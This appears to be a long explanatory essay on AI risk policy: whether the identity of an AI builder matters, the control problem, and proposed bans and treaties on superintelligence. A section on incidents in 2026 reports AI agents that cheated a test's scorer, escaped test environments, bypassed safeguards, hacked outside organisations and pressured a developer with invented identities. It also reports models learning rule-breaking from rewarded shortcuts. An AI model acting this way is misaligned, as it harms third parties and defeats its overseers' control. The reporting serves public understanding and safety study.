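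The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran required thorough monitoring of reactors and enrichment plants but left out military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Critics called this a serious gap. Coe and Vaynman reply that inspecting the bases could have given the United States targets for a later attack, so Iran might have refused any deal that required such inspections. American and Israeli aircraft bombed Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, so its fear of attack was reasonable.

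Intrinsic risk makes such a deal easier by reducing the temptation to cheat. Suppose that inspectors in the two-state game have some chance of catching a secret builder early enough for its rival to build too. If *q* is zero, a cheat gains 10 if it escapes and loses 5 if it is caught, so inspectors need a better than 67 per cent chance of catching it to deter cheating. If *q* is 5 per cent and the projects would fail together, the gain shrinks to 4.5 and the loss grows to 9.75, so a 32 per cent chance is enough. If *q* is above 9 per cent, a state that trusts its rival not to build has no reason to cheat. Inspectors then only have to maintain that trust, which may take fewer visits and expose fewer secrets.

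This could matter most in biology, where inspection is especially difficult. A weapons laboratory can be small and look much like a vaccine laboratory, so inspectors would need extensive access, including to commercial secrets. Governments spent more than six years negotiating inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention before the United States rejected the draft in 2001. A ban on mirror bacteria would be just as hard to verify, but a government that believed the scientists' warnings would have far less reason to break it.

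## Advanced AI: whether it matters who builds it

A government that believed the warnings about mirror bacteria would expect the bacteria to harm its own people, whoever made them. Some people say the same about superintelligence. Others think a superintelligence would do what its holder wants, so the danger depends on who holds it. The two groups disagree mostly about how likely the builder is to lose control of it.

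### Dr. Good, Dr. Amoral and Dr. Evil

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. Two of its founders, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, said it would make its work available to everyone, because they thought many AIs would be safer than a few. The journalist Steven Levy asked whether this would also help a "Dr. Evil". Altman answered that most people are good and together contain the bad ones, and that many AIs would do the same. But if Dr. Evil got hold of a single AI far more powerful than anything else, he said, nothing could counteract it.

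The blogger Scott Alexander replied with *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), which opens with a fable. In the 1920s some idealists fear that the first country with an atomic bomb will rule the world, so they invent a bomb that anyone can make from car parts and post the instructions to every household. But any mistake in building the bomb sets it off and destroys half the planet. The plan prevents a monopoly, but the whole planet is destroyed within a week.

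Alexander says that if Dr. Evil could use a superintelligence, people should "cry tears of joy", because it would mean that somebody could control one. Alexander worries more about a race between Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral. Dr. Good knows that a badly designed AI could destroy humanity, so he tests his for as long as it takes. Dr. Amoral wishes nobody harm but wants to finish first, so he skips the years of testing and wins any fair race. Dr. Good's best hope is that the most talented researchers join him. But if he publishes his work, Dr. Amoral can download it and switch on the AI while Dr. Good is still testing.

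So Alexander does think it matters who builds advanced AI. He thinks the risk from bad aims (*m*) hardly matters, but the risk from carelessness (*c*) could decide the outcome.

His argument assumes that AI is hard to control and that progress will be sudden. He imagines an AI that is as clever as a cow on 1 January and has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, by 1 February. Testing the January version would teach people little about the February one. He agrees that openness makes sense if progress is slow and control is easy, because many groups would have similar AIs and time to correct them. Dr. Evil would matter, he says, if an AI quickly became stronger than the American armed forces and still obeyed its owner. Publishing the research would be a mistake in that case too, since Dr. Evil could use it.

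Progress since 2015 has been fast but much less sudden than in Alexander's example, and several companies have kept pace with one another. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic said he believed he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with the company's Claude model, though Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026) notes that the claim is unverified. The pace since 2015 is some evidence against a sudden jump, but companies are now using AI to help develop its successors, which could speed up progress.

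### The control problem and the political problem

Bostrom separates the two dangers in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). The control problem is how to design AI systems that do what their designers intend. The political problem is how to get the people or institutions that hold such systems to use them for the common good.

The political problem arises only if the builder keeps control. Let *x* be the chance that the builder loses control with catastrophic results, and *y* the chance that a builder who keeps control uses the AI to cause a catastrophe. The total risk is

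*x* + (1 − *x*)*y*

Suppose better aims reduce *y* from 50 per cent to 5 per cent. Replacing a malevolent builder with an equally careful, well-meaning one then reduces the total risk by 36 percentage points if *x* is 20 per cent, but by only about 2 points if *x* is 95 per cent.

Bostrom worries mainly that openness would make *x* larger. If everyone has the same algorithms, competitors will be closer together, and the leader can't slow down without being overtaken. He imagines a safety method that takes six more months after the rest of the AI is finished, or one that makes the AI run a hundred times slower. Only a leader with a large advantage could use either method without losing the race to someone less careful. More competitors also make it more likely that one of them will go ahead without safeguards, as in the unilateralist's curse.

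The leading companies already face this problem. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait at least six weeks before it began training its next model. In The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* (2026), he calls that delay "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would still be ahead after six weeks of safety work, but not after Bostrom's six months.

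Bostrom also doubts Altman's idea that many AIs would keep each other in check. Humans competed with each other for thousands of years, and that did little to protect other human-like species. If the AIs are copies of one design, they may all have the same flaw, and openness makes copying easier. But he thinks some openness helps with control. Outside researchers may be less biased about a project's dangers than the people building it, so he wants developers to share their safety methods and be open about their goals.

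### Why the builder might hardly matter

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about superintelligence, argues in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) that it would kill people worldwide wherever anyone built it. To build a modern AI, programmers write a fairly small program that adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers until the AI behaves as they want, and nobody understands most of those numbers. Some methods that control weaker systems would probably fail on a much cleverer one. Engineers usually find such failures by trial and error, but here the first serious failure could kill everyone. If that is right, even a well-meaning builder would probably fail, because he can't get the experience he needs before his first attempt.

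Yudkowsky also argues that stopping one builder changes little. If Demis Hassabis tried to shut down Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory he runs, Google would replace him. If Google itself gave up, other companies would hire its researchers and buy the computer chips. In his view, shutting down 5 per cent of AI research would slightly delay everyone's death rather than save 5 per cent of humanity.

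But this second argument is about whether anyone can stop the technology, not whether all builders are equally dangerous. If DeepMind closed and its researchers moved to a more reckless company, the risk could rise. Only the first argument, that even a careful builder would lose control, implies that it doesn't matter who builds the technology.

One commenter in an online debate about pausing AI puts the chance of extinction at 95 per cent if anyone builds an AI with human-level general ability. On this view, a builder who was trying to end the world would be hardly more likely to do so than any other builder. The remaining 5 per cent only allows for the estimate being wrong. But if it is wrong because such an AI can be controlled, it could matter a great deal who builds it.

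### Odds that depend on the winner

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. *Some of the ways the IABIED plan can backfire*, an online reply, discusses people who put the chance of disaster between 10 and 90 per cent. They may think the real figure depends on who builds superintelligence first and how that builder works. A builder might test for longer, accept a slower but safer system, or let outsiders inspect the work. Each of these could reduce the chance of disaster, even if none reduces it to zero.

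The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton has estimated a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI wipes out humanity. That estimate could be an average across builders who pose very different risks. If a careful company posed a 5 per cent risk and a reckless one 30 per cent, and each were equally likely to build advanced AI first, the average would be 17.5 per cent.

It is hard to reduce the danger by backing the right developer. According to the reply, much of the danger arises because AI researchers disagree so radically about safety that the winner's approach is very unpredictable. Competition also limits how careful the winner can be. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, even the strongest team has to cut safety if a rival is close behind. So a company with excellent intentions and a two-week lead might be more dangerous than one with mediocre intentions and a two-year lead.

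A commenter on the same page points out that the odds also depend on what counts as a disaster. The commenter estimates a 10 to 30 per cent chance of extinction, but a 90 to 95 per cent chance of either extinction or a future in which humanity permanently loses nearly all its power. Someone with those estimates could think that who builds the AI has little effect on whether people stay in charge but a large effect on whether they survive.

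### AI as a tool

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen rejects the idea that an AI might act against its owners. In a 2023 essay for his firm, a16z, he writes that AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control. He argues that it has no goals and is no more likely to come alive than a toaster, and he asks what observation could disprove the fear that AI will cause human extinction. The dangers he accepts come from misuse by groups such as criminals, terrorists and hostile governments. He proposes to prosecute their crimes under existing laws and to use AI for defence. He thinks the greatest risk is that China will become dominant in AI.

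This is premise one of the outlaw argument in the stronger version, where the technology protects people when good holders have it. Andreessen has a financial interest in it, since his firm invests in AI companies, but that doesn't make it false. The weak point is the step from "not alive" to "under control", because a program can do something its owner never wanted without being alive or hating anyone. His focus on China also assumes that the Chinese government could control what it built. Officials there seem less sure, since they have been preparing for some of the same risks that worry American researchers, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

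The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan make a more cautious case about misuse in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They accept that AI will help some attackers and that the transition may be rough, especially for hospitals, schools and power grids with weak defences. But for years, free software has found security flaws on a scale no human could match, and defenders gained a lot from it because they had better access to their own systems. For biological attacks, they recommend guarding the steps that come after the AI's advice, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

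Defences like these would be useful even if Andreessen is wrong about control, because repairing a flaw keeps out both criminals and runaway programs. They might not be enough against a superintelligence, which could break in using methods no defender had thought of.

The next table applies the formula to three of these positions, using invented figures. In it, *y* is 5 per cent for a well-meaning builder and 50 per cent for a malevolent one. The chance of losing control, *x*, depends on how careful the builder is.

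| Position | *x* if careful | *x* if careless | Total risk: careful, well-meaning | Total risk: careless, well-meaning | Total risk: careful, malevolent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can control it | 94% | 96% | 94% | 96% | 97% |
| It depends on the winner | 20% | 80% | 24% | 81% | 60% |
| AI stays a tool | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 6% | 50% |

Choosing who builds a superintelligence is almost useless if nobody can control it, but if AI stays a tool, the builder's aims decide nearly everything. Between these cases, where control is possible but not assured, a careless builder who means well is more dangerous than a careful one who doesn't, as in Alexander's story.

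### Fear of a monopoly

A builder who solves the control problem could become extremely powerful. Krakovna (2016) writes in *Clopen AI* that many people are "justifiably afraid" of concentrating the power to create human-level AI and determine its values. Some people in the debate would prefer that nobody had such an AI, but would rather everyone had it than only one group, even a well-meaning one, which they consider the worst outcome. They accept that a single builder would have no rivals to race, but think dictatorship is a greater danger than a race.

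Alexander thinks this fear is out of proportion. Governments usually step in before a company becomes powerful enough to threaten them, and he would rather be ruled by the head of Google than see humanity destroyed. He adds that the United States mostly failed to press its advantage when it alone had nuclear weapons. But that monopoly lasted only four years, until the Soviet Union tested a bomb. The owner of an obedient superintelligence might be able to stop anyone from ever building another, and a permanent dictatorship could itself be a catastrophe.

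Openness might not prevent a monopoly either. Bostrom points out that if everyone has the algorithms, the advantage goes to whoever has the most computing power, often a government or a large company. If computing power is already plentiful and only one idea is missing, a small group might find that idea and overtake everyone else.

Fear of losing control of AI can lead governments to trust only a few companies, which would concentrate power. *Is AI really getting out of control?* (Krasodomski, 2026) argues that people should take Anthropic's warning seriously but not let it become a pretext for entrenching American laboratories.

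### The agent incidents of 2026

OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, though the company did not want them to. An agent is an AI model that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision, and a company may run many copies at once. OpenAI let three outside researchers work there for six days in total to examine what happened, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is their report. Two of the researchers were from METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third was from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety.

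Greenblatt, in a summary for Redwood (2026), says the researchers received about 1,300 records of the agents' work, nearly all from 7 to 13 July. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had placed in separate test environments used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat on a test of hacking skills. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face that grew out of the cheating. The most common reason for joining, in the agents' written reasoning, was to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. The researchers saw few signs that the agents were trying to deceive people.

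Nobody at OpenAI had to be malicious for this to happen, so *m* was zero for the builder. A lawful, well-meaning company still caused harm, which contradicts premise one.

There is good evidence that carelessness contributed. OpenAI had reduced the agents' safeguards because it thought the test environment was isolated. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) says OpenAI detected unusual activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. The scoring may also have encouraged cheating. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face* (2026), a Romanian news report, says the computer scientist Brad Knox and two co-authors found that an agent that couldn't solve a task got the same failing mark whether it admitted this or got caught cheating.

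If an agent scores 1 for success and 0 for failure, and loses no points for a failed attempt to cheat, then even a small chance of success makes cheating worthwhile. If it lost 9 points when caught, cheating would be worthwhile only if its chance of escaping detection were above 90 per cent. A more careful company could have set such a penalty, but doing so might also have trained the agents to hide their cheating better.

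Similar things happened at other companies, as Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) describes:

- On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three organisations. It had found the incidents by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs.
- On 5 August Meta said that one of its models had reached the internet during a test and hacked another company.
- On 18 September Google confirmed, after a newspaper's inquiry, that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May.

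These incidents are not independent, so they are weaker evidence than they first seem that replacing one leading company with another would not have helped much. A testing company called Irregular ran the tests at Google and Meta, and it said Meta's case involved the same problem with the test environment that Anthropic had already disclosed. One contractor's mistake may therefore explain several of the incidents.

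A case that Anthropic described in October is harder to blame on a badly configured test. While the UK government's AI Security Institute was testing the company's Mythos 5 model, the model used invented identities to pressure a real software developer. In a later review, Anthropic found it "very difficult" to steer the model away from the attack, even after telling it that it was on the wrong path and dealing with real people. Anthropic says its newer models are less likely to behave this way, so developers can apparently reduce the problem.

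Part of the cause may be how all the leading companies train their models. They reward a model for good results, and sometimes it finds a way to get the reward without doing the task. Financiarul describes an experiment in which Anthropic repeatedly rewarded a model for such shortcuts. The model then became more likely to break rules in new simulations, and in one exercise it attacked systems outside its task. Companies run tens of thousands of training exercises at a time and rely on other AI models to check them. They could check more thoroughly, but would probably still miss some shortcuts.

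OpenAI tightened its controls after the July attack, so it could have been more careful beforehand. At least some of the risk therefore came from carelessness (*c*) rather than being intrinsic (*a*). But two months of extra effort were evidently not enough, because in September another of its models bypassed safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models.

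Nobody can yet divide the risk precisely between *a* and *c*. The METR investigation did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to find out whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour or it emerged unexpectedly, work that could take weeks or months. The number of incidents is also unclear. Financiarul mentions more than 100 in which agents escaped their test environments and attacked outsiders, while *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) uses a much broader count, which includes incidents still under investigation that may turn out to be harmless.

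### Malicious use

People have also deliberately used AI to attack others. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms, some above $500,000. In November 2025 it reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude in a spying campaign against about thirty organisations, and had broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work in that campaign.

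Here the swap test supports premise one. An honest security firm using the same model would presumably have attacked nobody without permission. The builder was not malicious in these cases, so a responsible builder doesn't guarantee responsible users. Anthropic could close the accounts it found because the model ran on its own computers. The developer of an open-weight model can't cut off people who have already downloaded it.

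So far, malicious users have probably done more damage with AI than runaway agents have, partly through fraud. In 2024, criminals in Hong Kong imitated a company's executives on a video call and stole about $25 million. But the records of both kinds of harm are incomplete, because criminals hide what they do and companies may not detect or disclose what their agents do. People can also wrongly blame AI. After several large American organisations had computer failures in November 2026, the homeland security secretary passed on a suggestion that superintelligence might be responsible. Investigations pointed to ordinary technical faults, according to IBTimes UK.

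A careful builder may also have its AI stolen. In October 2026 a security start-up called Cathedral got into some of Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours, under a programme that invites researchers to look for flaws. RBC-Ukraine's *Пробили захист за 12 годин* (2026) ("They broke through the defences in 12 hours") says the testers reached staff messages and meeting notes but not the models themselves. An American official worried that foreign intelligence services could do the same. If a thief could take a finished superintelligence, its builder's good intentions would offer little protection.

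### From present agents to superintelligence

The incidents of 2026 weaken Andreessen's claim that AI is simply under its owners' control, but they do not show that a superintelligence would kill everyone. The agents were trying to pass a test, and people eventually noticed and stopped them. OpenAI said the incident did not affect customer data or the availability of services, though it did expose a limited amount of private data.

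They also fit several of the rival views. Someone who thinks the builder hardly matters can point out that well-funded companies with safety teams all failed. Someone who thinks the winner's practices matter can point to poor isolation, a bad scoring rule and a shared contractor. Kapoor and Narayanan could reply that stronger defences would reduce such security failures.

More capable models may follow instructions more reliably, as Anthropic says its newer ones do, but they may also do far more damage when they fail. Amodei warned in September that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. He sees unreleased models, but he also wants new rules for his industry. Even if his forecast comes true, it would be a much smaller disaster than the one Yudkowsky expects.

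Altman's position has changed since 2015. On 30 November 2026, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how far a superintelligence may exceed human abilities. They wrote that even a perfectly aligned AI, meaning one that reliably does what people intend, "may also be beyond our control" if it is vastly beyond human understanding. People might follow its advice because it is usually right, without being able to tell when it is wrong. This could happen without a malevolent builder or an obvious mistake. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned against a similar "handover" of society to AI.

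Comparing companies' incident rates would be more informative than counting total incidents. If companies with much stricter isolation and different training methods had far fewer serious failures per test run, this would suggest that practices matter, at least for present systems. If the rates were similar, more of the risk would seem to come from the technology itself. Anthropic's figure is three incidents in 141,000 runs, or about one in 47,000, but other companies haven't published comparable figures. A lower rate also doesn't necessarily mean fewer incidents, because a company that halves its rate and doubles its number of runs will have just as many.

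## Advanced AI: what a ban would do to investment and secret projects

Several proposals would stop every company from building superintelligence, including the careful ones. Supporters expect such a ban to leave secret builders without the chips and money they need. Critics worry that it would mainly remove the secret builders' competitors.

### The proposals in December 2026

In October 2025 a public statement called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of modern AI, signed it along with tens of thousands of other people. The statement does not specify which work would have to stop or who would enforce the prohibition.

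The next month the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, published a draft treaty with those details. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to restrict AI chips, training and research. The treaty would limit the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Anyone could train a model with up to 10<sup>22</sup> operations. Inspectors would have to approve and monitor training that used between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, and anything above 10<sup>24</sup> would be forbidden. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) notes that by 2025 about 30 models had passed 10<sup>25</sup>, which is ten times the treaty's upper limit. People could go on using existing models, but new ones would have to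 be much smaller.

Countries would also have to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into monitored sites. The H100 is a common AI chip from Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs about 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations a second, 16 would take about a week to reach 10<sup>22</sup> operations and about two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. The treaty is still a proposal, and Scher, Abecassis and colleagues acknowledged in its July 2026 conference version that the political will for it did not exist.

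In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026), the bill would permanently ban AI that surpasses human abilities in most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity. It would also pause work on any system trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and safety rules. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a banned system. Some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison, which Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

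By early November the House version had 12 co-sponsors, all Democrats, and neither version had received a hearing or a vote, according to *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment* (Heffernan, 2026), a hostile commentary. *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that Sanders plans to reintroduce the bill in the Congress that begins in January 2027. British legislators also have a bill against superintelligence, according to *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026).

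The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, another bill from Sanders, would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed laws on the safety of AI products, workers' share of the gains, electricity bills and several other matters. This would slow the growth of computing power, but existing data centres could keep running, and the bill sets no limit on training. An existing 20-megawatt site can power roughly 14,000 H100s, which could reach the treaty's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in less than a day.

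On 1 July, Siegel and Portuondo's *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* (2026) reported little support in Congress for a moratorium on data centres. In November the Democrats won both houses, and two weeks later leading and incoming House Democrats called for a national moratorium (Times Republican, *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium*, 2026). But the president opposes such rules. American Journal News' *Dems take first steps to curb data center expansion* (2026) puts the Democrats at 56 Senate seats, short of the 60 votes most bills need to overcome a filibuster and the 67 needed to override a veto. Even a mild bill about who pays for data centres' electricity stalled in the Senate after passing the House by 417 votes to 3 (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory*, 2026).

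Local bans are much further along. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) reports that voters approved 46 of 47 measures restricting data centres in the November elections. But a town's ban may only move the building to another town, so it limits local noise and electricity use much more than it limits AI.

### Why a secret project would struggle

A secret builder would need about 63,000 H100 chips running for six months to perform 10<sup>27</sup> operations, a hundred times the threshold in the superintelligence bill. At 2025 prices the chips would cost about $2 billion, and with cooling they would use nearly 90 megawatts, as much electricity as more than 70,000 American homes. Legal builders can afford far more. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced plans to spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years. The moratorium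 bill cites a data centre that Meta is building in Louisiana, which will use three times as much electricity as New Orleans.

According to MIRI, Nvidia designs most AI chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. A government that wanted to count new chips would therefore have only a few factories to watch, as with the raw material for CFC-11. Nvidia's share may shrink, as *Call Me A Radical* (Phillips, 2026) reports that Amazon unveiled a new AI chip of its own on 1 December 2026. But TSMC also made Amazon's earlier AI chips, so more designers would not necessarily mean more factories.

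Chips that companies have already bought are harder to control. If the world had ten million chips and owners hid 1 per cent of them, the hidden 100,000 would be more than enough for the project above. Scher and colleagues want governments to look for hidden chips with sales records, electricity data, surprise inspections and informers. They argue that old chips would matter even if new ones soon outnumbered them, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total.

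A ban could also cut off money from investors, since most of them are paying for products they expect companies to sell legally. They already react to possible restrictions. Pollock reports in *Bernie Sanders Wants a Data Center Moratorium* that chip and data-centre shares fell after the November elections on fears of slower construction. A fall in share prices doesn't show that anyone cancelled a project, but it makes raising money more expensive. A secret builder might eventually earn money by using its AI for trading or fraud, but it would have to pay for the chips first.

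Some AI developers also say they would rather stop. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, has indicated that he takes part in the race because it would happen without him. Hassabis and Amodei said in 2026 that they would support a pause or slowdown if others joined. They risk little by saying this while no such ban exists, but a ban they trusted would remove their stated reason for continuing, even if it never punished anyone. Employees may be willing to stop too. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes a researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind who support the bill. A secret project would have trouble hiring people who think the work could kill everyone.

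These arguments are most persuasive about companies and small groups. A large state could pay for the chips itself, hide them on a military base and order its scientists to work there. It might do so because it feared that its rival was cheating, as in the two-state game. Scher and colleagues think that large secret state facilities probably did not exist in 2025, but that governments may build them once they understand what superintelligence could do for them.

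### How a ban could backfire

The post *Some of the ways the IABIED plan can backfire* gives three ways a ban could make a disaster more likely. A ban might stop law-abiding companies but not an underground laboratory, which would then win the race. Companies that see a ban coming might work faster to finish before it takes effect. And a ban on publishing AI research might hold back safety research, because the two overlap so much.

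A commenter who defends MIRI's plan calls the first point the strongest, but replies that a ban makes a secret project less likely to exist, because it would have a harder time getting resources than it would now, when there are hardly any controls. But if the ban is weak, a secret project that does exist may be more likely to win.

Whether that makes a ban worse depends on what else happens while it lasts. Suppose, using invented figures, that without a ban a lawful company has a 95 per cent chance of building superintelligence first and a secret project has a 5 per cent chance. The chance of disaster is 40 per cent if the company builds it first and 80 per cent if the secret project does. The total risk is then 0.95 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 42 per cent.

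Now suppose a ban stops the lawful companies, and let *w* be the chance that a secret project finishes before the ban ends. If scientists use the time well and cut the later risk to 10 per cent, the total risk is 0.8*w* + 0.1(1 − *w*). This is below 42 per cent if *w* is below about 46 per cent, so the ban could make a secret project nine times as likely to finish first and still reduce the danger. If nobody learns anything useful during the ban, the later risk stays at 40 per cent, and the ban helps only if *w* is below 5 per cent.

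The effect on safety research therefore matters more than it may seem. In 2023 Soares said he supported interpretability research, which studies what happens inside AI models, but wanted researchers to keep results private if they could help build more powerful AI. The post raises the question of whether an underground laboratory would then go ahead without knowing about advances in safety. The commenter replies that governments already run a large system of classified research, and that safety researchers could join something similar, as physicists do at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. Most safety work would not need to be secret. This might allow the research to continue, but fewer people could check it, and the laboratory that most needed it would still be outside the system.

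The commenter accepts that companies racing to beat a ban would do some reckless work sooner, but thinks most of it would have happened anyway as they got close to building advanced AI. Doing it sooner may even be better, because the systems would be weaker. Companies might also behave more carefully to show that a ban is unnecessary.

Companies' actions after the November elections fit this last prediction better than they fit a rush. Besides delaying its next model, Anthropic promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on its successors, Phillips reports. OpenAI's leaders asked for shared safety standards so that cautious companies would not fall behind. But these are public promises made within a month of an election, and a company in a hurry would have good reason not to announce it.

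The commenter also sorts opinions by how hard superintelligence is to build and how likely it is to cause disaster:

| | Disaster very unlikely | Disaster very likely |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to build** | A ban backfires, because people lose the benefits through too much caution. | A ban probably backfires, because it favours builders who seek power, break rules and hide their work. |
| **Hard to build** | A ban probably doesn't backfire, but going ahead might have been better. | A ban could plausibly work. |

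The commenter thinks superintelligence is very dangerous and would take a lot of resources to build. The post describes it as moderately dangerous and fairly easy to build, and predicts that if the big companies stopped, people would again have to worry about someone building it in a garage, with existing AI models as components. The evidence so far favours the commenter, since the most capable models have come from builders with very large amounts of computing power. But even if superintelligence is hard to build now, it may be easy in ten years.

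### How long before a small group could build it

The waiting-time formula gives a rough idea of how quickly this could happen. Here *g* is now the factor by which the number of operations needed to reach a given ability falls each year. Scher and colleagues use an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that *g* is about 3, but the number of operations could halve in anywhere from 5 to 14 months, so *g* could be anywhere from 5.3 down to 1.8. In January 2025 Amodei guessed that it was about 4.

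Progress may have sped up since then. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because the company uses AI in its own research. METR measured what the models can do rather than how many operations they need. If the number of operations needed were also falling twice as fast, a *g* of 3 would become 3 × 3 = 9.

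Suppose that superintelligence would take 10<sup>27</sup> operations with today's methods, and that a hidden group can manage 10<sup>24</sup>, about two years' work for 16 H100s. The group needs a thousandfold fall:

| Yearly fall, *g* | Basis | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | Slow end of the 2024 range | 11.8 years |
| 3 | Middle of the range | 6.3 years |
| 5.3 | Fast end of the range | 4.1 years |
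| 9 | Twice the middle pace | 3.1 years |

The group would then need another two years to train the model. Nobody knows how many operations superintelligence would take, so the actual waits could be much longer or shorter. The estimates also describe progress by an industry with thousands of researchers who share much of what they learn. Some improvements work best in very large models, so a small group may benefit less than the average suggests.

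A ban that only limits chips or data centres lets most of this progress continue. At a *g* of 3, a data centre with no new chips could, after a year, do the work of one three times its size. If a ban also slowed research so that the same fall took twice as long, every wait in the table would double.

### Why the treaty restricts research

Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no alternative. At a *g* of 3, keeping the same level of ability out of reach would mean lowering their limit of 16 chips to about 5 after one year, 2 after two years and less than one after three. An H100 is 3 to 10 times as powerful as most home computers, so inspectors would have to start monitoring people's homes after about four years. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this and think it would be wrong to try.

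Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, reduced the operations needed by a factor of about 7 on its own, which equals roughly two years of normal progress. A sudden improvement like that would give inspectors no time to lower their limits. An entirely different way of building AI might need far fewer chips from the start.

The treaty would therefore restrict research on more efficient training methods and AI chips, and on ways of training one model across many sites. It would allow AI for specific purposes such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars. Inspectors would interview researchers, protect informers and check that permitted training used only approved methods. MIRI points to a programme that gave Soviet nuclear scientists peaceful work after the Cold War, which suggests governments could also pay AI researchers to do other work.

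*Why a research ban?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It*, admits that no law can stop people from thinking about algorithms at home, but argues that making it illegal to publish new ones would still deter perhaps 99.9 per cent of people and nearly all companies. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research. If there are 20,000, then 0.1 per cent is 20 people, whom the police could plausibly watch. But the 99.9 per cent is a guess, and those who carried on would probably include some of the most committed researchers. If 1 per cent carried on, that would be 200 people, enough for a serious laboratory if a government funded it.

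The number of human researchers also matters less if AI can do the research, so Scher and colleagues wanted to stop AI development before anyone built a system that could automate much of that work. In September 2026 the sponsors of the superintelligence bill claimed that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". If they are even partly right, limits on training are no longer enough, and governments would have to control how people use existing models. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this would be much more intrusive.

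### Objections on liberty and enforcement

Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that the superintelligence bill would punish people for what an AI might do later. The bill bans any system with a "precursor" trait, meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence. These traits include the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the ability to get round restrictions and hack into computers. The sponsors say current models have both abilities, so the bill would apparently outlaw products that companies already sell. Its criminal penalties also cover reckless violations, so a person could go to prison without meaning to break the law.

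This is a fair criticism of the drafting. A law meant to stop superintelligence before it exists has to ban something that comes earlier, but Congress could use measurable limits, as the treaty mostly does. With a limit on operations, a company at least knows in advance whether its next project is legal, though the limit would also cover some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones.

Under the treaty, governments would track chips, monitor AI training and keep lists of researchers, and an authoritarian government could abuse all of these powers. Scher and colleagues accept this but think the present course is worse, because one to ten people at a private company could end up controlling a superintelligence. This argument should persuade people who fear such a monopoly and think superintelligence can be controlled, but people who doubt that superintelligence is coming would see the surveillance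 as a harm with no benefit to offset it.

Enforcement would be hard even if both governments wanted it. One critic in the online debate says people "barely handle nuclear controls" and that a ban on AI would be far harder. The critic also expects rebellions against a ban, because AI researchers disagree so deeply about the danger that some would feel justified in continuing in secret.

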